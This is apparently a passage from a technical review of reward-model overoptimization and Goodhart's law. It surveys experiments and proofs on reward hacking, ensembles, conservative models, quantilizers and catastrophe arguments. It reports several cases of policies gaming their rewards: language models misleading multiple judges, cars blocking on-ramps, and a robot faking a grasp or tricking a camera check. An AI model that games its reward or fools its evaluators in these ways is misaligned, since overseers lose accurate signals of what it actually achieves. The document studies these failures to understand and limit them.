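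They used two optimization methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized and original policies. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for a thousand candidates. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

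$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. If, for example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 candidates. Beyond that point, adding candidates lowers the chosen response's gold score, and at about 24 million the gain is gone, even though the proxy score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it in a new experiment with up to 60,000.

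Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the harm from further optimization grew more slowly. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. A penalty on divergence worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

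Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If a policy may move a divergence of $K$ from its starting point, and the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

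$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, the comparisons support no further improvement, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. If it is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40 percent.

In the experiments, this formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain when the labels contained no errors, and about 95 to 96 percent when random noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

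Recent training runs with other kinds of reward have had similar problems. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model earned reward for medical answers that met a list of criteria. Its true score, measured on questions unlike those in training, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward for a legal reasoning model favoured surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout.

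### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the true value plus noise, so choosing a high score also selects favourable noise. The optimizer's curse is a case of this.
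- In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the true value over the usual range but not at the extremes that optimization reaches.
- In causal Goodhart, the score depends on something that accompanies the true value without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may favour length, and padding then raises the score without adding information.
- In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the score.

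Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their curves. Independent, normally distributed noise makes the gain smaller than predicted but can't make the true score fall, and the same is true of equally large errors in a world model. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves may not hold for systems capable of it.

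Noise can be more harmful if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies such effects without assuming that the errors are independent of the true values.

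A simple example produces the same rise and fall. Suppose the true quality of a language model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores 999 responses in a thousand exactly right. The remaining one is gibberish with a quality of −2, and the reward model scores it 10. Best-of-$n$ then gives these results:

| Candidates | Average true quality of the winner |
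|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | −2.0 |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculated an example with five possible outputs, in which the reward model overrated two rare, bad ones. A test on a hundred random responses would probably find no errors in this reward model. As optimization got stronger, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40.

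### Ensembles of reward models and conservative design models

Reward models, like world models, can be combined into ensembles, which are also weak where their members make the same errors. In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued from experiments with artificial labels that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human comparisons instead and found several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network share its way of representing text. Disagreement among them can reveal that they were trained on too few comparisons, but it may not reveal a distinction that the shared network fails to represent.

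*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a group of models as judges of another model's answers to school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but late in training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The model had apparently found answers that misled several judges at once.

The same problem occurs when the optimizer searches for an object, such as a molecule, instead of behaviour. A network learns to predict quality from a fixed set of past designs, and a search then alters a design to raise the prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) warns that this search is likely to find designs whose quality the network greatly overestimates.

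Its remedy resembles COMBO's. Training lowers the network's predictions for designs that the search would find and raises them for recorded ones. Under several assumptions, the network then underestimates the quality of the designs the search reaches. Choosing the strength of this correction involves the same compromise as choosing MOPO's penalty weight.

### Keeping an optimizer near behaviour where its score works

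A proxy reward usually works well for the behaviour its designer had in mind, but it can fail when a policy is trained to maximize it. *Correlated Proxies* tested this in a traffic simulation where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed, which correlates with short journeys when everyone drives normally. Cars trained on this reward learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while drivers behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

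The paper proves a limit on this kind of harm. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gains over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions, $\chi^2$ is 1. If those situations make up only a fifth, it is 4. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 in the first case and at least −0.25 in the second, so the narrower policy might be worse than the base policy.

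The experiments compared training on the proxy alone with training that adds a $\chi^2$ penalty. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
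| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone made all five policies worse than their base policies. Adding the penalty made all five better than their base policies, although the pandemic policy gained only about a tenth of what training on the true reward achieved. These results use the best penalty weight tested in each task, which would be hard to identify without the true reward. The language model's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, which enough optimization could also exploit.

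A penalty that compares only actions can miss small changes whose effects accumulate. In the glucose task, slightly smaller insulin doses look much like normal ones, but over time they push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions failed to improve on the base policy in both this task and the pandemic task. The penalty in Dreamer 4 also compares actions, so it could miss a similar slow drift.

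### A wrong world model and a wrong reward

The cars practised in the same simulator that determined their reward, so blocking the on-ramps did earn them reward and did not depend on a false prediction. By contrast, a plan that exploits an error in a world model fails by the agent's own measure. The planner predicts a return of 10 for pushing the cube, but the arm receives 0. Correcting the world model would increase the reward the agent collects, so a capable agent has a reason to correct it.

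The agent has no such reason to correct a wrong reward. Suppose the reward depends on a camera that checks whether the cube is on its spot, and the arm can hold the cube near the lens so that it appears to be there. The plan has a predicted return of 12 and earns 12. Gao and colleagues mention a real case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Correcting the reward to match the designer's intention would lower the agent's return as the agent currently measures it.

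Improving the world model can therefore make the outcome worse for the designer. Suppose placing the cube properly earns 10, but an inaccurate model predicts only 3 for the camera trick because it handles perspective badly, so the agent places the cube. After more training, the model correctly predicts 12 for the trick, and the agent switches to it. Its measured return rises from 10 to 12, while the value to the designer falls from 10 to 0. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that a perfect model is never exploitable, but a planner with a perfect model can still maximize the wrong reward. The paper also gives a construction that turns any case of model exploitation into one of reward hacking, but this practical difference between the two remains.

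A learned reward can be wrong in two ways. Dreamer 4, for example, learns to predict the rewards recorded in its data. New data can correct the predictor when its predictions differ from the rewards the agent would actually receive. But if the recorded reward is itself a poor measure of what people want, new data will have the same fault.

Overoptimizing a reward model is an example of the second problem, because the language model's training raises the score it is supposed to raise. Developers can correct the reward model by asking people to compare the new responses and retraining it on those comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. But the developers make this correction, and the language model's training doesn't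 reward it for having a more accurate reward model.

Even a capable agent can correct only the errors in its world model that it can detect. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, no score reliably distinguished the failing plans from the working ones before execution. Execution reveals a failure, but sometimes too late for the agent to benefit from correcting the error.

An agent can have a reason to correct an error and still not act on it. Most tested planners maximize predicted return and attach no value to finding out whether the prediction is right. The researchers collect the new data and retrain the model. To correct errors itself, an agent would have to represent its own uncertainty and plan to gather information, as the adaptive driver does when trying the side street. As capability increases, errors that recur and cause visible losses should therefore disappear sooner than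 errors that are rare or whose first consequence is irreversible.

There is less direct evidence that capability exposes faults in the reward. Gao and colleagues found no extra exploitation by their larger policy, but they compared only two sizes, and neither used a world model. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found abrupt transitions in some reinforcement learning environments. None of these experiments improved a world model while keeping a faulty reward fixed, so examples like the camera trick are the main support for that step.

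### From measured failures to catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law in his essay "Goodhart's Curse". Suppose designers give a powerful agent a measure $U$ that they hope matches their true values $V$. The agent's search for high $U$ will also find places where $U$ is much higher than $V$. This happens even if $U$ is accurate on average, or in every situation the designers considered, because a wide search reaches other situations.

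The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. In experiments on simulated robots and language models, optimization has repeatedly favoured behaviour that the learned score overrates, and the true score has often, though not always, eventually fallen. In most of these experiments, however, a simulator or a larger network supplied the true score, and failure meant a fallen robot or a bad answer. Extending these results to an agent with broad influence over the world, and to irreversible outcomes, is extrapolation.

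Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to formalize that extrapolation mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent maximizes a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. It knows the true environment perfectly, so the only fault is in the reward. They compare this agent with a policy that uses no information. A humanoid robot with random network weights falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The same robot pursuing a random reward function with superhuman skill might rearrange the world into something no person would want.

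They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between these two cases. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least a certain amount of information about the true reward:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \epsilon\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is a capable agent's highest average chance of bringing about any one specific outcome. The small number $\epsilon$ describes the expected value of optimizing an unrelated reward, and $D$ is the KL divergence between coin flips with those two probabilities. The first factor appears because a designer must specify enough safe outcomes for the agent to reach one of them.

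The size of the requirement depends heavily on $\epsilon$. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}} = 10^{-9}$, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is much less than many training sets. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, which amounts to assuming an extraordinarily small $\epsilon$.

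The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad does not help predict whether another is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with equal rewards. They argue that a designer could still need to cover a huge number of groups. It is an open question whether this holds for reward models trained on human judgements, which do generalize to some extent.

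### Quantilizers and limited optimization

If strong optimization causes the harm, designers could limit the optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can improve on the uninformed policy, if the optimizer stays close enough to that policy. The result shows that a suitable proxy and degree of restraint exist, but not how to find them.

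Jessica Taylor proposed a simple form of restraint, the quantilizer, in 2016. The designer chooses a base distribution $P$ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and a fraction $q$. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed formula for its choices, in which no action's probability exceeds $P(x)/q$. For any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, it follows that

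$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. If a person would cause an accident once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 1,000. The bound holds however wrong the score is, because the score doesn't appear in it.

The earlier gibberish example shows that quantilizing can help, but that $q$ is difficult to choose. Gibberish makes up a thousandth of the base distribution, so with $q = 0.01$ it makes up a tenth of what the quantilizer selects. The average true quality of those selections is 2.2, compared with −2.0 for the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates. With $q = 0.001$, the quantilizer selects gibberish every time.

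A trustworthy base distribution may be hard to find, particularly for tasks that no one knows how to do. The protection also weakens when the overrated behaviour is common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a second proxy whose largest error is on an output that the base policy already produces often. Optimization within a narrow family of policies ended at a true reward of 0.60 with the first proxy but only 0.04 with the second. The policy could exploit the error without moving far from its starting point.

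Repeated decisions create another problem because the increases in probability multiply. Quantilizing six actions in a row with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence a million times more likely. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but the agent then needs a trustworthy distribution over plans.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expresses doubt that limiting the amount of optimization is worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and so greatly reduces performance. It also describes myopic training, which limits how far ahead consequences can affect what the agent learns. In experiments it cites, Farquhar and colleagues found that this approach can prevent language-model agents from learning reward hacks that take several steps. As with a shorter planning horizon, the loss in performance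 is likely to be greatest in tasks where the benefits of a good action come much later.

### Agents that do not aim for high ratings

In essays from 2022, including "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans", Alex Turner argues against building an agent that aims to find plans an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent benefits from any plan that fools the evaluator, so its designers must make the evaluator robust to the agent's full search ability. Turner would prefer an agent that aims for the outcome itself and uses evaluations only as a means to it.

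In the cube task, an agent of the first kind would accept a plan that tricks its evaluator. An agent that wants the cube on its spot would be worse off with that plan. If it expected a very long search to find misleading plans, it would have a reason to stop early or search only among familiar plans. For this agent, an error in its own evaluation is like an error in its world model, because both keep it from achieving its goal.

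One reply to Turner's proposal is that any agent has to compare plans, and a strong search will select plans that benefit from errors in that comparison, regardless of what the agent cares about. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested had no aim of fooling a world model, yet longer searches often produced adversarial plans. Turner's proposal therefore depends on the agent controlling its own search as well as having the right aim.

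Developers use scores to select behaviour during training, and nobody has a reliable way to train an agent to care about the outcome instead of the score. Turner disputes that training on a reward normally produces an agent that seeks reward. Even if he is right, training on a faulty score can produce harmful behaviour, as it did in the policies that blocked the on-ramps.

The agent would also have to know when a search has become unreliable. Tian and colleagues' results are more encouraging on this point than on recognizing individual bad plans. Their test of how often a planner loses solutions it has already found could help an agent decide how long to search, even if the agent couldn't identify the bad plans. But the test still requires someone to judge correctly whether each plan succeeded.
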